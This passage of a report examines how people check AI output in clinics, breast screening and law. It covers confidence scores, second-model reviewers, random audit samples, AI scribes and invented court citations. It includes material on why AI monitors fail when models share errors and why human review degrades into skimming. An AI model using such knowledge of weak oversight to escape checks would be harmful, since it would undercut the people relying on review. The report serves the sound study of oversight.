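| Share a person must review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
| Share estimated with hindsight | 38% | 40% | 47% |
| Combinations of task and model within the error limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average processing time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

Asking the AI to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the required review from 100% to 49%, but the remaining errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 combinations. The self-check reduced review only slightly further and nearly doubled the processing time.

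Ahuja also reports that choosing the cut-off after seeing the errors understated the review burden by a factor of about 2.7. That figure comes from the plain tool alone, where the hindsight estimate was 38% and the tested one was 100%. For the tool with citations and confidence, the estimates were 40% and 49%, a factor of only about 1.2. A vendor who reports how much review its product saves should still say whether it set the cut-off before or after seeing the errors.

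The drop from 100% to 49% probably overstates the value of confidence scores. Because the plain tool gave no scores, the method required a person to review all its output, even on fund-term extraction, where it made no errors. An office that had measured the tool's error rate on each task could have safely reviewed much less of that work. Most of the documents were also synthetic and tidier than real ones.

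The scores were not very good at separating right answers from wrong ones. On average, a wrong item had a 63% chance of receiving a lower confidence score than a correct item, compared with 50% for guessing. If the clinic's risk scores were equally weak and followed normal curves, the 30 riskiest drafts would include about 2.3 of the five dangerous ones. The nurse would catch 1.8 dangerous drafts, compared with 2.5 if she checked every draft. To match full review in this example, the scores would need to rank a dangerous draft above a safe one about 74% of the time.

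### When confidence scores fail

An AI's confidence score can still be used to sort drafts even if the AI is overconfident, which is a common objection. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 65% of the time when it reports 85%. The drafts with the higher score are still more likely to be right, and the clinic can work out the true percentages from its own records.

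Sorting drafts by score fails when nearly all of them have the same one. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, when asked how confident they were, small language models gave a score close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Larger models may do better, but Ahuja found that stated confidence was barely better than guessing when models summarised real fund filings.

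The scores can also shift even if the cases stay the same. In *PRAIB* (2026), which tested AI reviews of scientific papers, every model was more confident than the typical human reviewer. GPT-5's confidence was higher by 0.04 to 0.39 points, depending on the instructions and the conference. It is unclear how much of this gap was overconfidence, because the human reviewers may have been underconfident. Still, the clinic should retest its threshold whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

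### A first pass by another model

A second model could read every draft and send the nurse only those in which it finds a problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a version in which one model breaks its answer into steps and defends them, while another looks for weaknesses and then accepts, challenges or rejects the answer.

This works poorly if both models make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI graders with people on 5,003 judgements, for example about essays and chatbot replies. When a grader called Jev was most confidently wrong, language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's least certain cases to a language model improved on the best single grader by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight.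 Many of the judgements were subjective, so some of the shared "errors" may arise because AI graders and people apply different standards.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

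*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found more varied errors. Three leading models checked whether AI agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. These results are encouraging but don't prove that the errors were independent. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two independent models that were each wrong a fifth of the time would overlap by about 11%. Models might also make mostly different mistakes but share the ones they are most confident about.

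In the clinic, if a second model shared three of the five dangerous errors, it could flag at most two of the five dangerous drafts. Among 30 flagged drafts, the nurse would catch about 1.6 dangerous ones, fewer than the 2.5 caught by checking every draft. Comparing the models' answers wouldn't expose the three shared errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, an error that both models make consistently produces no contradiction.

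Giving the second model better evidence may help more than choosing one from another company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an AI's analysis of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but usually no agent acted on it. The ibuprofen reply is similar if the drafting system never looked at the medication list. A second model told to compare every recommended medicine with that list could catch the conflict, even if it would have written the same draft from the patient's question alone.

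### Sampling the drafts nobody reviews

A clinic that reviews only flagged drafts can't tell how many errors the flags miss. A random sample of the others can show this. If a share q of them is dangerous, the number the clinic must check to have a probability P of seeing at least one is

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − q).

For a 5% error rate, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives sample sizes of 14, 45 and 90 for a 50%, 90% and 99% chance of finding at least one error. In the worked example, only one in 70 unflagged drafts is dangerous, so a 90% chance of finding one takes about 160 checks, or 16 working days at ten a day. If the nurse recognises only 80% of the errors she sees, she needs about 200 checks.

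Ten extra checks a day would take her about 33 minutes and hardly affect her other work. She would still catch about 3.1 dangerous drafts when the flags include four, and the sample would raise her total from 2.3 to about 2.5 when they include only three. The clinic should mix the sampled drafts into her queue without marking them, because she might skim a draft if she knew the software hadn't flagged it. Similarly, when US cytology laboratories rescreen 10% of cases, the first reader isn't supposed to know which slides a colleague will check again.

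Lawyers use the same method when software helps them search through documents for a lawsuit. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, describes an elusion test, in which lawyers read a random sample of the documents they did not plan to review or hand over. They use the share of relevant documents in the sample to estimate how many they would have missed. Courts can require the test. In a 2023 case published by FindLaw, a company had to sample the emails its search terms had left out.

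ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unreviewed pile can make the whole process look better than it is. Suppose the flagged pile contains four dangerous drafts and the nurse catches three. The sample correctly suggests that one more was left unflagged. The clinic might count only the three she caught and the one left unflagged, and conclude that she caught 75%. She actually caught three out of five, or 60%, because she also read one dangerous draft and missed it. A second person therefore needs to recheck some of the drafts she approved.

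The clinic should also draw samples from each type of message. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined software that looked for 28 kinds of social information in clinical notes, such as housing problems and substance use. The software agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The clinic's overall average could likewise look good even if its replies about one group of medicines were often wrong.

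Results from flagged drafts can't replace results from a random sample, because performance on hard cases can differ greatly from everyday performance. In one part of *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automated scorer's positive findings were correct 67% of the time among deliberately difficult cases and 96% of the time in a representative sample, though the second figure is based on only 24 findings.

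### A queue of hard cases

If the flags work, they remove most of the easy drafts and leave the nurse with the difficult ones. One likely advantage is that she has less reason to expect the next draft to be fine, because four of the 30 drafts in her queue are dangerous (13%), compared with 5% of all 100. But she also loses the easy drafts that gave her a mental rest and reminded her what a normal reply looks like.

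The worked example assumes that 30 flagged drafts tire the reviewer no more than 30 ordinary ones. If flagged drafts tired her twice as fast, her detection rate would fall by two percentage points with each draft after the tenth. She would then catch about 2.6 of the four dangerous drafts instead of 3.1, barely more than the 2.5 she would catch by checking everything.

Hard drafts also take longer. If each one took eight minutes to check, 30 of them would fill half the shift before she made any edits. The clinic should time flagged drafts separately and set her limit in minutes, because 30 drafts could take less than two hours to check on one day and four on another.

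## Review in clinics and hospitals

Hospitals ask clinicians to check AI-drafted replies to patients, notes written from recorded consultations, and AI readings of scans. These reviewers know the subject, and most could do the task unaided. A radiologist can check an AI reading against the scan, but a doctor checking a note usually has only a memory of the conversation.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

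In 2023, two Californian health systems began testing software that drafts replies to patients' messages, much like the software in the invented clinic. When a message arrives, the software sorts it into a category, such as test results or medicines, and a language model drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The clinician sees the message and the draft together and clicks "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The second button lets the clinician reply without using the draft, which is an important difference from the invented clinic, where the nurse has to deal with every draft.

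Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, studied 10,679 replies by 122 physicians at UC San Diego. Fifty-two had volunteered to receive AI drafts and were randomly assigned to two groups that started three weeks apart. The other 70 were a comparison group. With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading each message and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, but the time from starting a reply to sending it didn't change significantly. A typical message had taken 26 seconds to read and 70 to answer, so the drafts added about six seconds of reading and may have saved about four of writing.

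These times don't measure checking separately, because the reading timer stopped when the physician clicked a button, and any checking done while editing counted as writing. The system also added a line by default stating that the physician had reviewed and edited the message, so the line isn't evidence that the physician checked it.

A physician may need to change much of a draft reply, as one published example shows. A patient wrote about a weight-loss drug, and the draft offered to prescribe the 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had in stock. Though nothing in the draft's wording would have prompted the change, the physician kept the pleasantries but replaced the offer with a concern that the dose was fairly high and couldn't be split, and asked what the patient thought about side effects.

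*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, clinicians used 20% of the AI drafts available to them when they replied. The times below run from opening a message to sending the reply.

| | Share of drafts used | Time per reply before | Time per reply with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
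| Primary care physicians and advanced practitioners | 15% | 211 s | 221 s |
| Primary care nurses | 11% | 491 s | 463 s |
| Clinical pharmacists | 44% | 283 s | 313 s |
| Digestive and liver physicians and advanced practitioners | 24% | 276 s | 284 s |
| Digestive and liver nurses | 29% | 478 s | 469 s |

Overall, the drafts made no significant difference to time. The study included only 14 nurses and eight pharmacists, so their separate figures are rough. Still, the nurses took eight minutes per reply, so the invented clinic's six minutes by hand seems realistic.

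The Stanford clinicians still reported less strain. Their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their work exhaustion fell too. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page, even if it takes as long. But only 73 of the 162 clinicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of the improvement.

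A simple calculation helps explain why drafts may save so little time when clinicians can ignore them:

time saved per message = u × s − (1 − u) × g,

where u is the share of drafts used, s the time saved on each of those, and g the time spent looking at a draft before rejecting it. Suppose the clinic's nurse uses 20% of drafts and spends half a minute on each one she rejects. If she skims the drafts she uses, she saves 2.8 minutes on each, or about ten seconds per message overall. If she checks them fully, she loses about 26 seconds per message.

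Drafts for messages that need no reply waste even more time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York. Their system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Staff used 19.4% of drafts. If that is a share of the messages they answered, they used only about 4% of all drafts. Using a draft cut reply time by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

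### Errors in the replies

Time studies like these don't measure how many mistakes reach patients. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians used AI drafts to answer 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained deliberate errors. Thirteen to 15 physicians (65% to 75%) missed each error. Seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one addressed all four errors.

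The physicians' detection rate is much closer to the 20% assumed for the nurse's skim than to the 80% for her full check. At 30%, three or four of the clinic's five dangerous drafts would reach patients each day. The simulation put no real patients at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which may have raised the detection rate, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

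It is less clear how often real drafts are dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises 23 studies. In one, GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. That figure comes from an older model and a high-risk specialty, so a general clinic should measure its own rate.

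In live use, clinicians edit most of the drafts they choose. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a near-universal need for edits. One live study in the review found that clinicians used 17.5% of drafts, and only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all drafts, clinicians sent about one in seven of the drafts they used almost unchanged.

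Editing was much rarer in *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), an experiment at an Indian eye hospital. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing a draft, or telling the AI what to change.

| | Writing | Editing | Instructing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Share of drafts changed | – | 24% | 35% |
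| Average time when the draft was changed | – | 50 s | 85 s |
| Answers rated harmful, out of 144 | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Editing a draft took the surgeons about as long as writing an answer themselves, so almost all the time saved came from drafts they left unedited. Judging from the figures, they spent about 21 seconds on each of these, which is enough to read about 55 words once but leaves little time to look anything up.

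Still, other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the AI-assisted answers as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. This is partly because the answers written without AI were very short, averaging 90 characters compared with 335 for edited drafts. The questions were also general, with no patient record to check, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors like the one in the ibuprofen reply.

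The surgeons corrected some clear mistakes, such as a draft's claim that cataract surgery involves no needles. But one surgeon, who would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, left in advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". A reviewer who applies that standard all day will gradually replace his own advice with the AI's. Hospitals may welcome some of that because it makes advice more consistent, but they should decide which advice to standardise.

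### Better drafts and fewer of them

The New York system's developers refined its instructions, and use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so one style is unlikely to suit a whole clinic.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, went further and estimated how far drafts are from what clinicians would write. They compared AI drafts with expert replies to real messages, sentence by sentence, and calculated two shares:

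- precision, the share of the draft that the clinician would keep
- recall, the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains.

With minimal instructions, three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers drafted replies with an average precision of 7% and recall of 26%. By these measures, a clinician would delete 93% of the draft and still have to write 74% of the reply. Training the models on 144,000 past conversations raised precision to 15% but cut recall to 16%, so a clinician would delete less of the draft but have to write more of the reply.

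These figures overstate how much editing clinicians would do. The method treats one clinician's reply as the right answer, although clinicians answer the same message differently, and it counts any other content as a deletion, even if it is harmless. A more useful finding for reviewers is that the models were poor at asking patients for more information. If a patient writes about a sore knee, for example, a clinician may need to ask about other medicines before giving any advice.

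The New York researchers recommend using drafts more selectively. A clinic could skip drafting replies to messages that need no answer, such as "thank you". The hypothetical nurse would save the time she would otherwise spend looking at those drafts, without any loss of safety.

### Notes written from recorded visits

An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then drafts a clinical note. The clinician reads the note, corrects it and signs it into the patient's record. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that in one comparison of products, signing in and launching the scribe took four to seven steps. Most products also required the clinician to copy and paste the note. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

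*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Nine family doctors each saw four simulated patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Documentation took up 36.3% of the visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one, a reduction of 69.1%.

That reduction leaves out most of the review, because the researchers counted typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation but not reading the AI's note. The time between the end of the conversation and the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209 with the scribe, though this could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). The whole visit took 861 seconds with a scribe and 923 without, a difference that was also not significant. The scribe clearly freed the doctors from typing while the patient was talking, which is valuable, but it did not clearly shorten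 their day.

The savings in real clinics are smaller. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026) describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters' time in the electronic record fell by 13.4 minutes (margin of error 9.1 to 17.7) relative to other clinicians' over the same period, and their documentation time fell by 16 minutes. Time in the record outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly.

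For a doctor who sees 16 patients in those eight hours, a saving of 13.4 minutes is about 50 seconds per visit. One more minute spent checking each note would erase it. Most adopters had chosen to use the scribe, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

Haimovich and Fazel describe two randomised trials that also found modest time savings. In the first, with 66 practitioners, scribes cut time spent on notes by about 22 minutes a day and reduced work exhaustion. The second compared two products among 238 physicians. One cut time in notes by 9.5% compared with usual care, and the other made no significant difference, so a clinic can't assume its own product will match a published result.

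Large totals can obscure how modest the time savings are for each physician. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a deployment at Kaiser Permanente that reportedly saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks, an average of less than 14 minutes per physician per week.

### What the notes get wrong

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked 31 physicians at UC Davis Health to look for errors in an AI scribe's drafts of their own notes. The physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the scribe produced over two months.

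| Type of error | Share of notes | Share rated a serious risk if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one serious error. One note for a patient with ankle pain included an instruction to start aspirin, which the physician had not proposed. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

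The true rates could be higher, because the same physicians both reviewed the notes and judged whether they contained errors. They typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, and nobody compared the notes with the recordings. If a physician had forgotten a detail that the note left out, the omission would not count as an error. The physicians had also volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer notes than asked.

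Records of editing can't show how many errors the physicians fixed. Among the 960 notes with data, the typical note had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of notes had no changes. Since 68% of the rated notes had no reported problems, a careful physician could reasonably leave many notes alone. Physicians' averages varied widely, from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, and this variation is harder to interpret. Some physicians may be checking less, while others may be rewriting notes in their preferred style.

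Interviews with 30 clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) give a better idea of what clinicians look for. AI scribes sometimes mixed up the people in the room, and one note gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Scribes also turned "possibly this" into a firm diagnosis and left out symptoms that the patient had denied having. These denials matter because without them a later doctor can't tell whether a symptom was absent or nobody asked about it.

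Omissions are hard to spot in any draft, and the timing of the review makes them harder to spot in a visit note. The clinician can't check the note until the conversation is over, and may not get to it until the end of the day, after several similar visits. To notice that the note leaves out dizziness, the clinician has to remember the patient mentioning it. Reading a fluent note that leaves it out can interfere with that memory.

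A clinician could check an AI scribe's note against a recording of the visit, but products differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript. O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence for checking the note. Keeping the recording until the clinician has signed the note would be a reasonable compromise, although playing back a 15-minute visit would take far more time than the scribe saves. A searchable transcript, linked to each sentence of the note, would be more practical.

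### Is clinician review a safeguard?

Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that clinician review is a fragile safeguard. With an AI scribe, clinicians move from writing notes to checking them, the shift Feigh described, and most of the notes look good enough that clinicians are tempted to only glance at them. An organisation that bought the scribe to save time may also come to see slow checking as wasteful. Preston and colleagues doubt that training or accountability can make up for a badly designed process.

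Some of the work also moves to other people. If the note records an option as a decision, a receptionist may book a test that nobody ordered, or a colleague may have to work out what the doctor meant. These people were not at the appointment, so they are even less able to check the note.

Preston and colleagues base their argument on earlier research and did not measure missed errors themselves. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, is consistent with their account. Respondents said they checked an average of 70% of AI-written documents line by line, and those who trusted the AI more checked less completely. 64% of respondents had come across a clinically relevant error. People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true share of documents checked is probably below 70%.

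Other evidence is more encouraging. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition only has to reproduce what someone said, whereas a scribe also chooses what to leave out. A reviewer may spot a nonsensical word much more easily than a missing symptom.

The notes that scribes replace are also far from complete. In one nursing study, 50.5% of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud were missing from the written record. O'Kane and colleagues also report that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information, but more likely to invent it or add unnecessary detail. An imperfectly reviewed scribe note could therefore still be better than one written by a rushed doctor. Ekstrom looked at six published evaluations of scribes in real use, and none reported a structured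 comparison of how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story.

A saving of 50 seconds per visit is credible, but nobody knows how much of it comes from faster writing and how much from incomplete checking. So a hospital that reports the saving should also report how many serious errors remain in signed notes.

Preston and colleagues suggest letting clinicians write the most important judgements themselves while the AI helps them organise and recall the rest. For instance, the doctor could dictate the diagnosis and plan and let the AI scribe draft the history. That leaves less to check where a mistake would matter most. O'Kane and colleagues found that clinicians approved notes most often when they had drafted them with the AI, though approval doesn't prove accuracy. Clinicians can also state important findings aloud during the visit, including negative ones, so that the scribe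 can record them.

### AI and a human reader for the same scan

Breast screening offers much stronger evidence, because researchers can follow women for years to find out which cancers radiologists missed. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either suspects cancer, they or their colleagues discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. AI can be used in this process in several ways.

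The AI can act as a second reader that alerts the radiologist only when the two readings differ. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied such a system among 463,094 women in Germany's mammography screening programme. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. This happened in about 1.5% of the examinations read with AI and led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

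In this design, the radiologist makes a judgement before seeing the warning, as in cognitive forcing, but does extra work on only a few cases. The same software labelled many mammograms as normal beforehand, so the radiologists weren't wholly independent of it. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the group whose mammograms were read with AI, compared with 5.7 in the other group. However, radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed despite statistical adjustment.

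AI can also replace one of the two radiologists who initially read each mammogram. In a Stockholm study of 55,581 women, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI assess every mammogram. One radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, and the two radiologists found 250. Radiologists still discussed every suspicious case and decided whether to call the woman back.

### The MASAI trial

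The Swedish MASAI trial tested a third arrangement, in which an AI risk score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

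| | Two readers, no AI | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found before the next screening | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI cut the number of readings by 44%. At roughly a minute each, the 48,444 avoided readings would have taken one radiologist about 800 hours. The trial did not measure reading time, so the time saved could be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each image.

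The most important result is the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening appointment. They include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. In the trial's final report, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% narrowly met that standard.

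The result shows that radiologists could do 44% fewer readings without a large increase in missed cancers. This is much better evidence than hours saved or a staff satisfaction survey. The difference of 11 interval cancers could be due to chance, so it doesn't prove that AI reduced them.

The higher sensitivity needs more caution. In this trial, it is

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

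With AI, sensitivity was 338 ÷ 420, or 80.5%. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, so treating them would not benefit the women. Both kinds raise the measured sensitivity, and longer follow-up could help distinguish them.

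At least one radiologist looked at every mammogram in MASAI, and the AI's score determined only whether a second one did, so the trial also doesn't show that hospitals can leave scans unread. The radiologists were experienced, and the trial used one AI system in one country. Less experienced readers might rely too heavily on the AI's score, as many did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

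For the invented clinic, the closest equivalent to the arrangement MASAI tested would be for one nurse to check all 100 drafts and a second to recheck the ten riskiest. At five minutes per check, the second nurse would need 50 minutes. This would take more staff time than leaving 70 drafts unread, but it would match MASAI's arrangement much more closely.

### Time, evidence and feedback

In all three tasks, the AI is right often enough that checking feels unproductive, and the clinician remains responsible for the result. Otherwise, the conditions for a good check differ considerably from task to task.

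| | Replies to patients | Visit notes | Mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Messages compete with visits and other work | The next patient is waiting, or the working day is over | Readers work through batches at their own pace |
| Evidence to compare with | The message and the record, if the clinician opens it | The clinician's memory, and sometimes a transcript | The image, often with earlier ones |
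| Feedback on missed errors | A complaint or a patient who gets worse, if anyone makes the connection | A colleague may notice a discrepancy much later | Interval cancers, which screening programmes can trace |

Mammogram readers have the best conditions for checking. They have all the evidence in front of them, and their screening programmes can eventually find many of the cancers they missed. Clinicians answering patients' messages have most of the evidence but may not open it. Clinicians checking notes are often in the worst position, because they can't go back to the conversation and may never learn that something was left out. A hospital should therefore be cautious about applying results from breast screening to its AI scribes.

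Some of these differences come from choices that hospitals can change. They can keep the transcript until the doctor signs the note, or reserve time for checking after each visit. They can also link later events to the notes and replies that clinicians approved. If a patient who received the ibuprofen reply comes in with a bleed two weeks later, the clinic could trace the reply and tell the nurse what she missed. Hospitals already connect records this way for cancer screening, but most published studies of drafted replies don't track what happens after the clinician sends them.

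## Review in law, finance and public administration

A nurse who approves a draft containing harmful advice for a patient may never hear about the mistake. Lawyers are much more likely to hear about theirs, because the other side looks for weaknesses in each court filing. Lawyers also sign their filings, and a judge can fine them for citing a case that doesn't exist. If personal responsibility were enough to make people check AI output, lawyers would rarely cite invented cases.

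### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It held 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill AI.

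The total tripled in under ten months, but this doesn't show that lawyers became three times as careless, because more people now use AI and judges know what to look for. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. The database also can't show what share of all filings contain invented cases, because it leaves out false citations that no court noticed.

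Counts of British court cases involving AI problems differ because they cover different cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases of undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Barrister Matthew Lee's tracker, which covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases, reached 100 cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

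Experienced professionals make some of these mistakes. A senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search, so she may not have thought of herself as using AI, let alone reviewing its output.

### Checking one citation

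Suppose an AI-drafted brief states that a landlord must repair broken heating within 14 days and cites a court decision as authority. A lawyer checking the citation has to answer three questions.

1. **Does the case exist?** The lawyer looks up the name and reference number in a court database and confirms that they belong to the same case. This takes a minute or two and needs no legal knowledge, so a clerk could do it.
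2. **Does it say this?** The lawyer opens the decision, finds the passage and reads enough around it to see whether the judge was deciding the point. The judge may only have been summarising the losing side's argument, or the 14 days may have applied to a different kind of repair.
3. **Is it still good law?** A higher court may have reversed the decision, a later case may have overruled it, or parliament may have changed the statute. Lawyers usually look this up in a citator, a service that lists later decisions and how they treated the earlier one.

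Invented cases attract the most attention, but they are the easiest of these errors to catch. A real case with a false description passes a check that the case exists. In one UK immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin's database records one invented authority and four that the lawyer misrepresented. A clerk who checked only whether the authorities existed would have found one of the five problems.

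Even a lawyer who knows that a filing contains false quotations may not check whether it describes the cases accurately. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and more than 200 trained staff, and he chaired its AI subcommittee. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

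The output of specialised legal software still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents gave false or misleading content at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer tools may do better, but a tool can link to a real case and still describe it wrongly.

### How checking uses up the time saved

A lawyer who writes a brief without AI normally reads the cases while researching it, so the second check takes no extra time. With an AI draft, the lawyer still has to read the cases, but does so afterwards, and it feels like an additional task. These invented figures are for a brief with 20 citations.

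| Minutes | By hand | AI draft, checking only that cases exist | AI draft, all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cases and writing, or prompting the AI | 300 | 10 | 10 |
| Confirming that the cases exist | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reading the cases | 200 | – | 200 |
| Checking that they are still good law | 60 | – | 60 |
| Editing the draft | – | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 560 | 90 | 350 |

The AI appears to save 470 minutes if the lawyer checks only that the cases exist, and 210 if the lawyer does all three checks. More than half of the larger saving therefore comes from skipping work the lawyer would have done by hand.

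Bad citations reduce the saving further. If it takes 30 minutes to find, read and work in a replacement, four bad citations cut the saving from 210 minutes to 90, and seven eliminate it. A lawyer who knows the 20 cases can check an AI draft quickly, while one working in an unfamiliar field has to read everything and is also more likely to miss an error.

### What courts require

Courts have mostly responded by enforcing lawyers' existing duty to take responsibility for what they file. Some explicitly require a check. UNC Law Library describes a new rule in one southern US state that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. The accuracy requirement matters more, because it covers real cases that a filing misdescribes.

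Penalties for lawyers who file false AI citations vary widely. A New York federal judge ended a lawyer's case as a sanction and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and he was fined and referred to the state bar (Law360, *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*).

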